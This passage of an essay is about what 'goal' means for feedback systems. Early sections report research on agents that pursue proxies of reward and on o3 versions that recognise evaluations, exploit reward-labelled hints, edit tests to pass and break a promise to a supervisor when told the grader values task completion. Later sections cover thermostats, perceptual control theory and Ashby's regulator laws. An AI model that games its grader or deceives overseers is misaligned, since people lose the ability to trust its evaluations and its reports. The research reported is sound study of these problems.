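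In *CoinRun* (2023), a player running to the far end will often bump into the coin on the way, so scores alone can hide the failure. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right still got a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Its network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the updates during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent therefore moved past the positions valued most by the part of the system that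 came closest to representing reward. Neither that part nor the part that chose the actions responded properly to the coin.

The same experimenters trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In a third game the only reward came from opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were scarce. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

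These results support Turner's claim that reward can train a system to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. They are also a problem for Wright's analysis. Moving right became common because it led to the coin, so the analysis implies that the CoinRun agent runs right for the sake of the coin. But an observer who moves the coin will conclude that the agent is heading for the right-hand end. The analysis correctly describes where the behaviour came from but wrongly predicts what the agent will do next.

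### Models that reason about their graders

Unlike the CoinRun agents, language models have a concept of being scored. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared versions of the company's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They examined the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of cases in which it recognised this kind of test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training had included no such tests. More general reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased, both in these tests and in tests of ability.

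In one test the share of reasoning about oversight rose steadily while the total length hardly changed, so the model was not simply writing more. But a model can mention a grader without being influenced by it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no significant net change in the rate of misbehaviour in one of their tests, even though such reasoning had become more common there. It was also rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

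The model's response to hints about its score is more informative. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a late version of the model exploited a hint labelled "reward", and the model increasingly exploited hints labelled "score" or "grade" during training. It did not exploit hints labelled "cost" or "loss". The label would not have mattered if the model had been using any conspicuous clue.

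Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, went further and changed what the model believed about its grader. A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

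A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 per cent if they said it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, company leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

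Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. One open model had learned to pass programming tests by editing them, and its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In another model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence of a trend during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the versions studied were not the o3 that the public used. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break its promise much less often. Even so, a 78-point gap between two copies that differ only in which set they read is hard to explain unless the late version's beliefs about its grader affect what it does.

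This departs from the one-number learner, but it doesn't quite make the late version a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. Like von Glasersfeld's jogger, the model acted on a belief it already had. A future reward was not among the causes, because the documents were fiction and the promised approval was never going to arrive.

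Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its Claude Fable 5 model. When they pushed the model's activity away from this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore one of the present causes of the model's behaviour.

People still disagree about whether such findings explain the faults noticed in everyday use. A 2026 essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author can easily get Anthropic's Claude Opus to acknowledge that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, but finds it nearly impossible to get it to stop producing such work. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was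 satisfied, ought to change its behaviour. Schoen replied that the evidence increasingly shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The author accepts that they do this in some settings, but thinks the habits seen in ordinary use are a separate phenomenon.

Changing what the model believes will earn reward can distinguish a reflex from the pursuit of reward. A reflex will persist, just as the one-number learner keeps choosing A when its updates are off and the reward has moved to B. In the promise test, the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed, so there, at least, it was doing more than repeating a habit. One commenter on the essay suggested that the difference may depend on how easily a model can guess what its grader wants. If the grading criteria are complex and the tasks resemble real work, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the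 user asked.

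## The goal as an intermediate variable

An observer who has watched the CoinRun agent can predict that it will run to the right-hand end of a new level by treating that as its goal, without knowing anything about the network that controls it. People predict thermostats, cats and one another in the same way. A goal used to make such predictions is an *intermediate variable*, a quantity that summarises how causes are related to behaviour. It need not correspond to any part of the system being predicted.

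Let m stand for a mechanism, d for a disturbance and y for the outcome, so that y = F(m, d). For a heated room, m covers the heater, its controller and the walls, d is the weather, and y is the temperature indoors. A goal g assigns a single value, g(m), to each mechanism. It is a good intermediate variable if knowing g(m) nearly fixes the outcome for every disturbance in a stated range:

|F(m, d) − g(m)| ≤ ε, for every m in M and every d in D

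M is the set of mechanisms we want to describe, D is the range of disturbances, and ε is the largest error we will accept. If the goal and the outcome are different kinds of quantity, a rule that converts one into the other replaces g(m). Anyone who uses the definition has to state M, D and ε, because anything has a goal by this test if ε is large enough or D is narrow enough.

### Three ways to keep a room at 20 degrees

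Suppose four identical rooms each lose 200 watts for every degree they are warmer than the outside air. Three have a controlled heater that gives up to 5,000 watts. In the first room, a bimetal strip switches the heater on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. In the second, a gas capsule swells as it warms and gradually closes a tap, which cuts the flame by 2,000 watts per degree and puts it out at 21.25 degrees. In the third, a caretaker watches a thermometer and turns a steam valve by hand, keeping the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. The fourth room has a heater that always gives 2,500 watts.

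| Outside (°C) | Strip | Capsule | Caretaker | Constant heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.5–20.5 | 20.7 | 19–21 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 19.5–20.5 | 20.2 | 19–21 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 19.5–20.5 | 19.8 | 19–21 | 17.5 |
| 0 | 19.5–20.5 | 19.3 | 19–21 | 12.5 |
| −10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 |

When the outdoor temperature is between 0 and 15 degrees, all three controlled rooms stay within a degree of 20. The room with the constant heater warms and cools with the weather, so no single number predicts its temperature nearly as well. "The caretaker and the two thermostats have the same goal" is therefore a factual claim that could have been false.

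Knowing that the goal is 20 degrees lets someone predict the rooms' temperatures without working through the mechanisms. To predict them from the mechanisms, they would need the strip's switching points, the tap's response, the caretaker's habits, the heat loss through the walls and the weather forecast. They can also use the goal to predict the effect of disturbances that nobody has tried yet. For example, visitors who give off 1,000 watts have the same effect as air 5 degrees warmer outside, so a party on a chilly evening should leave all three rooms near 20.

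As with the laboratory bath, if the feedback is G times as strong as the losses, a fraction 1/(1 + G) of each disturbance gets through. For the capsule, G is 10, so a 15-degree change outside changes the temperature inside by about 1.4 degrees.

The summary fails on a night of −10 degrees. All three heaters run at full power, but 5,000 watts can keep a room only 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, so each room settles at 15. Turning the strip's dial up to 23 makes no difference. The outcome now depends on the heater's power, which the goal leaves out. A room with the same strip and a 7,000-watt heater would stay near 20, so two mechanisms with the same g(m) would have different outcomes. The summary also fails on an afternoon of 27 degrees, because none of these devices can cool a room.

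Mechanisms with the same goal respond differently to other disturbances. If someone puts a lamp under the bimetal strip, the strip stays warm, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. If the lamp were under the caretaker's thermometer instead, the caretaker would probably feel the chill and stop trusting the reading.

The number 20 is also useful only for questions about temperature. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a car's cruise control. A driver who knows the set speed can work out how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will burn, because the system varies the fuel to keep the speed constant.

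### Summaries and hidden things

Psychologists have argued about quantities of this kind under the name *intervening variables*. The American psychologist Edward Tolman wanted to explain which way a rat turns at a fork in a maze. Its choice depends on when it last ate, what it has found down each path, and much else. In 1938 Tolman proposed breaking this complicated function into simpler, named parts. "Drive", for example, would stand for whatever the feeding schedule contributes. An experimenter who knew a rat's drive could then predict its choices in many situations.

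Tolman's reason was that nobody could test every combination of conditions. Five conditions with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, but only 50 levels to study one at a time. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) did not find this very convincing, because someone still has to check that the parts combine as the theory requires. Nobody can test the heated rooms in every kind of weather either, so a claim about the whole range from 0 to 15 degrees rests on a few measurements and an assumption that nothing odd happens between them.

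MacCorquodale and Meehl complained mainly that psychologists were using the name "intervening variable" for two kinds of concept. The electrical resistance of a wire only summarises how much current a given voltage produces in it. If that summary is true, the wire has that resistance, and there is no further question of whether the resistance exists. Physicists take an electron, however, to be an actual thing, and all the laws that electrons explain could hold even if electrons did not exist and something else was responsible. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed to keep "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance and to call concepts like the electron *hypothetical constructs*.

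They gave three marks of an intervening variable. First, we can trace every word in its definition back to observations. Second, statements about it are correct if and only if the observed laws are correct. Third, we can calculate its size by grouping terms in the equations for those laws. A hypothetical construct has none of these marks, because it carries what they called "surplus meaning", a claim that some unobserved thing or process exists.

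Using an intervening variable commits a theorist to little, because the same factors can be grouped in different ways. The psychologist Clark Hull had written a rat's "habit strength" as the product of four factors, such as the number of rewards and the delay before each one. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 sets of intervening variables that could be made from different combinations of these factors. All of them give the same predictions, so convenience is the only reason to prefer one.

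Hypothetical constructs have to meet a higher standard, since they can be false even when every prediction comes true. Freud's *libido* began as a harmless general name for sexual needs. Later it was said to flow, get dammed up and return to earlier channels, although the nervous system has no such channels. The word had come to name a hidden entity instead of summarizing needs, but no one had announced the change or looked for evidence that the entity existed.

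People can easily do the same with "goal". At first, "the capsule's goal is 20 degrees" summarises how a room behaves in different weather. Someone who adds that the capsule *compares the room with* 20 degrees is claiming that something inside the device represents that temperature. That claim is false even if every row of the table is correct, because the only temperature built into the device is the 21.25 degrees at which the tap shuts.

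A pure summary still has some factual content. We can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it turns a needle, and the two methods agree as a matter of fact, not by definition. Similarly, an experimenter could estimate a room's goal by opening a window or by lighting a second stove. The two estimates would nearly agree in the rooms with a thermostat or a caretaker, but not in the room with the constant heater.

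Tolman may have meant his variables as more than summaries. Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, argues that Tolman believed in real mental processes, and that behaviourists and their opponents both misread him. MacCorquodale and Meehl had noticed that Tolman once illustrated his idea with a diagram of Hull's that referred to hidden bodily processes, and they considered this a lapse from his own definition. If Amundson is right, the diagram may have been closer to Tolman's view than the definition was. The distinction between summaries and real processes is useful either way.

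### Three things called the goal

The word "goal" is also ambiguous, which matters for the argument about causes. Suppose the owner of the room with the capsule wants the temperature to be between 19 and 21 degrees. This range is a *designer's standard*, which someone uses to judge whether the device is working. The device's *reference value* is 21.25 degrees, the temperature at which the tap shuts. If it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles at 19.8 degrees, which is the *state reached*.

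The designer's standard, the reference value and the weather can each change independently. If the owner decides that 23 degrees would be nicer, the room stays as it was until somebody adjusts the tap. If somebody raises the tap's closing point by 1 degree, the room settles about 0.9 of a degree higher, whatever the owner wants. On a colder night, the room settles at a lower temperature even though nobody has changed their mind or touched the tap. The laboratory bath likewise settled below its setting.

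An experimenter's standard can differ from a participant's reference value in the same way. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), Powers describes a pilot who holds the artificial horizon above the centre mark to lose height. An experimenter who had asked for level flight would record an error, but the pilot is keeping the instrument where they want it.

Many arguments about teleology shift between different meanings of "goal". A homing torpedo's goal can mean the collision it will reach, which seems to lie in the future. It can also mean the reference value in the torpedo's controller, which affects how it steers, or what the navy wanted, which the torpedo fails to achieve when it hits a decoy. Nothing in or around the torpedo fits all three descriptions, but combining them makes the goal appear to be a single thing that lies in the future, steers the torpedo now and determines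 what counts as success.

The g(m) in the definition stands for the state reached. People often read it off the reference value, as we do when we look at the dial of a thermostat. This works well only if the feedback is strong.

### Powers's perceptual control theory

According to William Powers, the goal of a living thing is a real signal in its nervous system. He and two colleagues began developing this idea, *perceptual control theory*, at a veterans' hospital in Chicago in the 1950s. The theory holds that an organism controls its own perception. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone adjusting a shower, who controls how warm the water feels.

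Powers thought one of Wiener's diagrams had misled a generation of psychologists. In the diagram, the reference value enters the feedback loop from outside, along an arrow labelled "input". This makes sense for machines, since people set their dials. But psychologists were used to calling a stimulus an input, so they thought the arrow represented something an animal senses. Powers argued that an animal's reference signals come from inside it, where nobody else can set them, and that "purpose" is another name for such a signal.

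A driver and a cruise control can both hold a car at 65 miles an hour. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a passenger can slow the cruise control by pressing a button, but can only ask the driver to slow down. The driver may then do so, ignore the request, or speed up to annoy the passenger.

The theory still has to explain what sets the signal inside the driver. Powers proposed a hierarchy in which the output of a higher control system sets the reference signal of a lower one instead of moving a muscle. In the chapter's example, Mr Smith walks to a shop to buy a newspaper, wants it so he can check share prices, and checks them because he hopes to retire at 60. We move up the hierarchy by asking why he does something and down it by asking how. Powers suggested eleven levels for humans. The hierarchy explains each goal by a higher one, so the signals at the top need a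 different explanation.

The theory gives another account of rats pressing levers for food. Powers treats the rate at which food arrives as something the rat controls. If a rat keeps this rate at 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter requires 20 presses for a pellet, the rat will press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter goes back to 10 presses but adds 1 free pellet a minute, the rat will press only 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets a minute it will stop.

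Powers reported that experiments confirmed both predictions: rats press faster when each press earns less food, and stop pressing when they get enough free food. He acknowledged that very demanding schedules would add another disturbance. Someone who thinks reward only strengthens the habit of pressing would not expect free food to reduce pressing so precisely. For Powers, one measurement of the rat's preferred rate is enough to predict its behaviour on many schedules. The preferred rate is therefore a good intermediate variable, whether or not a nerve in the rat carries a signal for it.

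### How to find out what someone is controlling

An organism's actions have many effects, but it controls only some of them. Mr Smith's walk takes him to the shop, exercises his heart and wears out his shoes. Powers proposed the *test for the controlled variable* to find out which effects a person is controlling. The experimenter guesses that the person is controlling some variable, disturbs it, and works out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it changes much less than that, the guess may be right. The experimenter must also check that the person can sense the variable, because people cannot control what they cannot sense.

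*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how to test a guess about someone's goal by introducing a disturbance and watching the response. If Mr Smith is out for exercise, he should refuse the offer of a lift. If he wants a newspaper, he should turn round when told that the shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction has some left. The test has an advantage over asking him, since people may hide their motives or not know them, and it also works on animals and babies. One disturbance is rarely enough, because Mr Smith might, for example, refuse the lift because he doesn't get into cars with strangers.

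The test is more precise in the laboratory. Powers asked practised participants to use a control stick to keep a short bar of light on a screen level with a row of dots. A computer set the bar's position by adding a slowly changing random disturbance to the position of the stick. Participants could detect the disturbance only by watching the bar. In runs of about a minute, the bar's typical distance from its target was about 2 per cent of the full scale. Powers estimated that the feedback was at least 30 times stronger than the remaining error, so only about 3 per cent of the disturbance was left uncorrected.

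The correlation between the disturbance and the stick was usually above 0.99 in magnitude, because participants moved the stick in almost a mirror image of a disturbance they could not see. The correlation between the bar and either of these was usually below 0.1. The bar was still the only route by which the disturbance could affect the hand, and its correlations were low because the participants controlled it so well. A psychologist looking for the cause of the hand movements would normally rule out a variable with such low correlations.

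In another version, Powers changed how the stick affected the bar, so that the same movement had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Most participants did not notice the change and kept the bar just as steady. But the relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to compensate exactly for the stick's new effect. That relation therefore reflected the properties of the apparatus rather than a law of human behaviour.

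Powers then put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved two of them one way and the other two the opposite way, and participants chose one bar to hold still. He compared how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated. On his scale, 0 meant no control and negative numbers meant the participant was steadying the bar. The chosen bar scored between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and 1. Participants lost control of the chosen bar when he covered it with cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

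Participants could also control more abstract features. For example, they could keep two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. They could choose any one of at least 16 features to control with the same screen and stick, so the apparatus did not determine which one they controlled. An observer could not have identified the feature from a single movement of the stick, because each movement affected all four bars at once.

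The test can only distinguish between variables that somebody has thought of. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) studied 28 people who followed a moving target with a joystick. They compared whether people control the distance they see between the cursor and the target, or the distance from the cursor to where the target will be if it keeps its present speed. Controlling the second distance would help because what people see takes at least a tenth of a second to affect their hands.

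For targets that moved smoothly up and down, the second model fitted better when the assumed delay was more than 120 milliseconds. For irregular targets, it fitted better only when the delay was over 300 milliseconds, so people were probably not using the target's speed the way that model assumes. "Keep the cursor on the target" describes both tasks equally well, but people seem to have controlled something different in each.

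### Whether there is a signal

Some followers of Powers think his theory overturns ordinary ideas of cause and effect. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, calls the thermostat a "teleological machine" and holds that linear cause-and-effect explanations are always wrong for systems with negative feedback. He imagines a graph of a room's temperature and its heating bills. The thermostat senses only the temperature, which hardly changes while the bills vary widely, so nobody could find a formula that predicts the bill from the temperature.

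This is a good argument against looking for such a formula, but it doesn't show that causes work differently in a loop. Powers himself calculated a loop one step at a time, working out how the error moves the hand and then how the hand changes the error, and each of these steps is ordinary cause and effect. With feedback of strength 30, a hand that made the full correction at each step would overshoot further and further. If it moves only 1/31 of the way each time, the calculation gives the same final result as his equations for the whole loop.

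The reference signal is also a present cause, like the position of a thermostat's dial, and *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explicitly rejects the idea that a future state has effects in the present. Perceptual control theory is therefore compatible with Ashby's ban on future causes. It conflicts only with the broader claim that nothing we could call a goal helps cause behaviour. If "goal" means the reference value, Powers is right that a goal helps cause the behaviour of any system that contains one.

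The remaining disagreement is over which systems contain such a signal. Watt's governor has no separate signal for the desired speed, and no part of it compares the desired speed with the actual speed. The engine settles at the speed where the steam that the valve lets through balances the load. That speed depends on the weights, the linkage and the boiler pressure, so an engineer can change it by altering the linkage. Because the speed stays nearly the same under a wide range of loads, the governor's goal is still a good intermediate variable.

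The governor would also pass Powers's test. If an experimenter increased the load, the speed would fall much less than it would without the governor. Disconnecting the weights from the engine, which corresponds to covering the bar on the screen, would end the control. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a system controls a variable, but not that it contains a separate reference signal.

Powers's equations lead to the same conclusion. He defines the reference value as the value the sensed quantity has when no disturbance is acting, and says he has assumed nothing about what is inside the organism. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the reference value is then an intervening variable. It becomes a hypothetical construct when he identifies it with a signal in the nervous system. If Powers replied that the governor's linkage is a reference value in another form, then having a reference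 value would mean only having some feature that affects where the system settles. That is true of the governor, but it would imply nothing about nerves.

He has better evidence for people. When he asked participants to hold the bar "in some other position", they chose a new position and held it there just as accurately. Nothing had changed in the apparatus, so something must have changed in them, though probably not the strength of their feedback. In the room with the capsule, making the tap five times more sensitive would also raise the temperature, but it would make the temperature noticeably steadier. The participants were no steadier than before, as we would expect if each had changed something that works like a dial.

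Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, tried to measure that setting in 20 adults. Each person followed a moving target with a joystick for 45 one-minute runs, the last 15 at least a week after the rest. The researchers used the first 15 runs to fit a model of each person. The model had four adjustable numbers, including a reference value for the distance between cursor and target.

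The models then predicted each person's later cursor movements with a typical error of 2.05 per cent of the target's range on the same day and 1.82 per cent at the later session. Models fitted to other people did only slightly worse, at 2.11 and 1.91 per cent. Although everyone was told to keep the cursor on the target, the reference values were often not zero, and they differed consistently from person to person. Parker and colleagues found that the four fitted numbers together explained 41.3 per cent of the variation in the models' accuracy, compared with 36.5 per cent without the reference value.

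These results show that the reference value is useful in describing people, but they are weaker evidence for a signal. The comparison of percentages concerns which runs the model fitted well, and does not compare models with and without a reference value. The data also cannot distinguish a person who wants the cursor 3 pixels above the target from one who wants it exactly on the target but sees it 3 pixels lower than it is, because the model subtracts the perceived distance from the reference value, which gives both the same error. Parker and colleagues recommend such models for telling people apart and simulating them, whether or not the nervous system works in the same way.

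This question arises in biology over how the body regulates its temperature. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* gives the traditional account, in which a "thermostat" in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, keeps the body at a set point. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes a newer account, in which shivering, sweating and the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin each belong to a separate feedback loop that starts to work at its own temperature. In this account, no part of the brain compares the body's temperature with a single target. The temperature settles at a *balance point* between the loops, like a cane stuck loosely in the ground with ropes pulling it in different directions.

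If a room has a heater that comes on below 19 degrees and a fan that comes on above 21, it will usually be at about 20, although neither device is set to 20 and they are connected only through the air. According to Imeri, the body's loops act in a sensible order without a central controller, because those that use the least energy start first. Narrowing the blood vessels takes little energy, for example, so it begins before shivering. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* suggests that each loop's threshold could be called a set point, but warns that the term is misleading if it implies one fixed target for the whole body.

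Fever does not show whether the body has a single reference level for temperature. A person whose fever is rising shivers and reaches for a blanket despite being warmer than usual. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* attributes this to a higher control system raising the reference level. But the illness could have raised the thresholds of the separate loops, as in the account that Imeri came to prefer, and the patient would shiver just the same. "The body's goal has gone up to 39 degrees" is a correct summary on either account. To tell them apart, a physiologist would have to interfere with the loops one at a time. If a single signal sets them all, changing that signal should shift the thresholds for shivering and sweating together. If the loops are independent, it should be possible to shift one threshold without the other.

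## How goals help in designing and comparing feedback mechanisms

A goal that summarises what several mechanisms do can also be the standard for choosing between them. Without a stated goal, "better controller" has no meaning. For example, suppose the laboratory bath's dial is still at 37 °C when the surroundings cool from 10 to 0 °C one night, and an engineer is considering four controllers.

Two of them use proportional control. The weak controller is the bath's original one, with a strength of 0.9, and the strong controller has a strength of 9.9. The integral controller ignores the present error and keeps a running total of past errors, supplying 1 degree a minute for each unit of the total. The combined controller uses both the error and the total:

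heating = 0.9(r − T) + 0.25 ∫(r − T) dt

A running total of the error stops changing only when the error is zero, so the integral and combined controllers can settle only at 37 degrees. The weak and strong controllers settle below that temperature, as proportional control normally does in a cold room.

| Controller | Where the water settles at 0 °C | Largest error, in degrees | Heat once settled, in degrees a minute | Sensor delay that makes swings grow |
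|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 33.3 °C | 3.7 | 3.33 | 1.9 min |
| Strong | 36.6 °C | 0.4 | 3.66 | 10 s |
| Combined | 37.0 °C | 0.7 | 3.70 | 1.5 min |
| Integral | 37.0 °C, eventually | 0.9 | 3.70 | 6 s |

With the combined controller, the water cools to 36.3 degrees in two minutes and then returns to 37 without overshooting. After nine minutes it is within a tenth of a degree of 37. The integral controller overshoots because its total is largest just as the water gets back to 37. The temperature then swings above and below the setting about every six minutes, still by more than a tenth of a degree after 45 minutes.

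Even people who agree that the bath should be "at 37 degrees" could disagree about which controller is best. If they care about where the water ends up, the combined controller is best. If they can't tolerate an error of more than half a degree at any moment, only the strong controller is good enough. Engineers often use the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over the first hour this is 0.18 degrees for the combined controller, 0.29 for the integral and 0.37 for the strong, so by this measure the integral controller, which keeps swinging, is better than the strong one, which holds steady slightly too low.

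Now suppose the owner's only goal is to use as little heat as possible while keeping the water above 33 degrees. The weak controller is best, because it uses 10 per cent less heat than the combined one, and the strong controller comes second. The controllers are unchanged, but the new goal reverses their earlier order, which was combined, strong, weak when they were judged by where the water settled.

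In this comparison, every dial is set to 37. If the engineer can also turn the dials, the weak controller set to 36.7 and the strong one set to 33.4 will both keep the water just above 33 on the cold night. But when the surroundings are at 10 degrees, the water rises to 34.0 with the weak controller, which wastes heat, and only to 33.2 with the strong one. A full statement of the goal therefore includes the conditions in which it applies and what the designer can change.

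Ashby (1956) argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that success over a long period needs its own definition, because it doesn't follow from success minute by minute. A thermostatic water bath, for example, could be judged after a year's use by whether it never failed badly or by whether its average deviation was less than half a degree. A bath that was 20 degrees too cold for nine days and exactly right for the rest of the year would fail the first test but pass the second. One success in three is good for someone with three lottery tickets but not for a defendant facing three murder charges.

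### Disturbances, outcomes and the goal set

Ashby had a general form for such comparisons, which he later set out with the information engineer Roger Conant. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances, D, include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the hunter's posture. The regulator, R, is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and S is the rest of the system, including the movement of the bird and the gun. R and S together determine an outcome in Z, the set of possible outcomes. The *goal set*, G, contains the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird.

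If the disturbance d leads to the response r(d) in the regulator and the event s(d) in the rest of the system, and ψ is the rule that turns the two into an outcome, then R is a good regulator when

ψ(r(d), s(d)) is in G, for every d in D

For the bath, D contains the two temperatures of the surroundings, R is the heating and Z is the temperature of the water. If G runs from 36.5 to 37.5 degrees and the water must stay in that range at all times, only the strong controller is a good regulator. If the engineer ignores the first ten minutes after the surroundings cool, the combined controller also qualifies, but the integral controller doesn't, because the water temperature is still swinging too widely. If G is everything above 33 degrees, all four controllers qualify.

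A goal set separates success from failure but doesn't rank the successes. Ranking them requires a number, such as the heat used or the root-mean-square error. Conant and Ashby mention a third kind of criterion, the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how varied they are and is zero if the outcome is always the same. It applies even to outcomes without a numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

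The goal set is a standard that a designer chooses. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that it isn't a physical property of the system. A robot's designer may choose the set as a specification, and a biologist studying an organism may choose it to represent a hypothesis about how the organism evolved. An observer has to supply the set before testing whether a system stays inside it.

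### The law of requisite variety

Ashby used the general form to prove a limit on what any regulator can do. Suppose the bath is at 37 degrees and one of four things happens. A heater then responds once, and we look at the resulting temperature.

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater adds 1 degree | Heater adds 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cold flask, −3 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Draught, −2 | 35 | 36 | 37 |
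| Small cold flask, −1 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Nothing, 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 |

Suppose a heater can only stay off or add 1 degree. If it adds a degree after the large flask and stays off during the draught, the water ends at 35 degrees in both cases. If it adds a degree after the small flask and stays off when nothing happens, the water ends at 37 degrees in both cases. The four disturbances then lead to two outcomes, and no other rule for the heater can reduce them to one.

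The reason is that no temperature appears twice in the same column. With two settings, the heater can therefore produce a given temperature after two disturbances at most, and four disturbances must lead to at least two temperatures. In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby called the number of possibilities *variety*, and usually took its logarithm. If V stands for variety measured in this way, the *law of requisite variety* is

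V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Measured in bits, four disturbances have a variety of 2 and two responses have a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1. To bring the water back to 37 degrees every time, the heater would need four settings. A heater that could add anything from 0 to 5 degrees in whole steps could produce 37, 38 or 39 degrees after any of the disturbances. Ashby pointed out that such a regulator also lets someone else control the outcome by choosing the target, while the regulator deals with the disturbances.

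Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the possible arrangements of a table, so no new circuit or material can overcome it. He admitted it is obvious in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different exposure and distance must have a camera with at least twenty settings. He thought the law would be more useful in large systems, where intuition fails.

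The law assumes that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If the bath has a lid that keeps out the draught, one setting will deal with both "draught" and "nothing", and the heater needs less variety. Ashby gave an example in which a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar has whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks, gin and sherry, are enough to please any of them, because both men will accept sherry. Ashby extended the law to such cases by subtracting a further term for the variety that the surroundings absorb without help from the regulator.

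The regulator also needs information about which disturbance has occurred. Ashby therefore restated the law as a limit on communication, under which a regulator can remove no more variety than it can transmit. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million, so he can't counter every manoeuvre however good his judgement.

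Ashby's law sets only a minimum for the regulator's variety. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, read it as requiring similar variety in the regulator and the system, and warn against a regulator with far more states than the system. Extra states may well be expensive or confusing, but the law includes no penalty for them.

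Enough variety does not guarantee success either. A heater that can stay off or add 2 degrees has the same variety as one that can stay off or add 1, but the first can hold the water at 36 or 37 degrees, and the second at 35 or 37. If the goal set is 36 to 37 degrees, only the first can meet it. A designer can use the law to reject regulators with too few responses, but needs the table to choose among the rest.

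### The good regulator theorem

The controllers compared so far act only after an error has occurred. With a thermometer outside the bath, a controller could instead measure the surrounding temperature E and supply 0.1(37 − E) degrees of heating a minute. As soon as the surroundings fell from 10 to 0 degrees, it would raise the heating from 2.7 to 3.7, and the water would stay at 37. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of regulation superior because it can in principle be perfect. In their example, when a cow is exposed to a stream of icy air, its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and responds early enough that its brain temperature rises without falling first.

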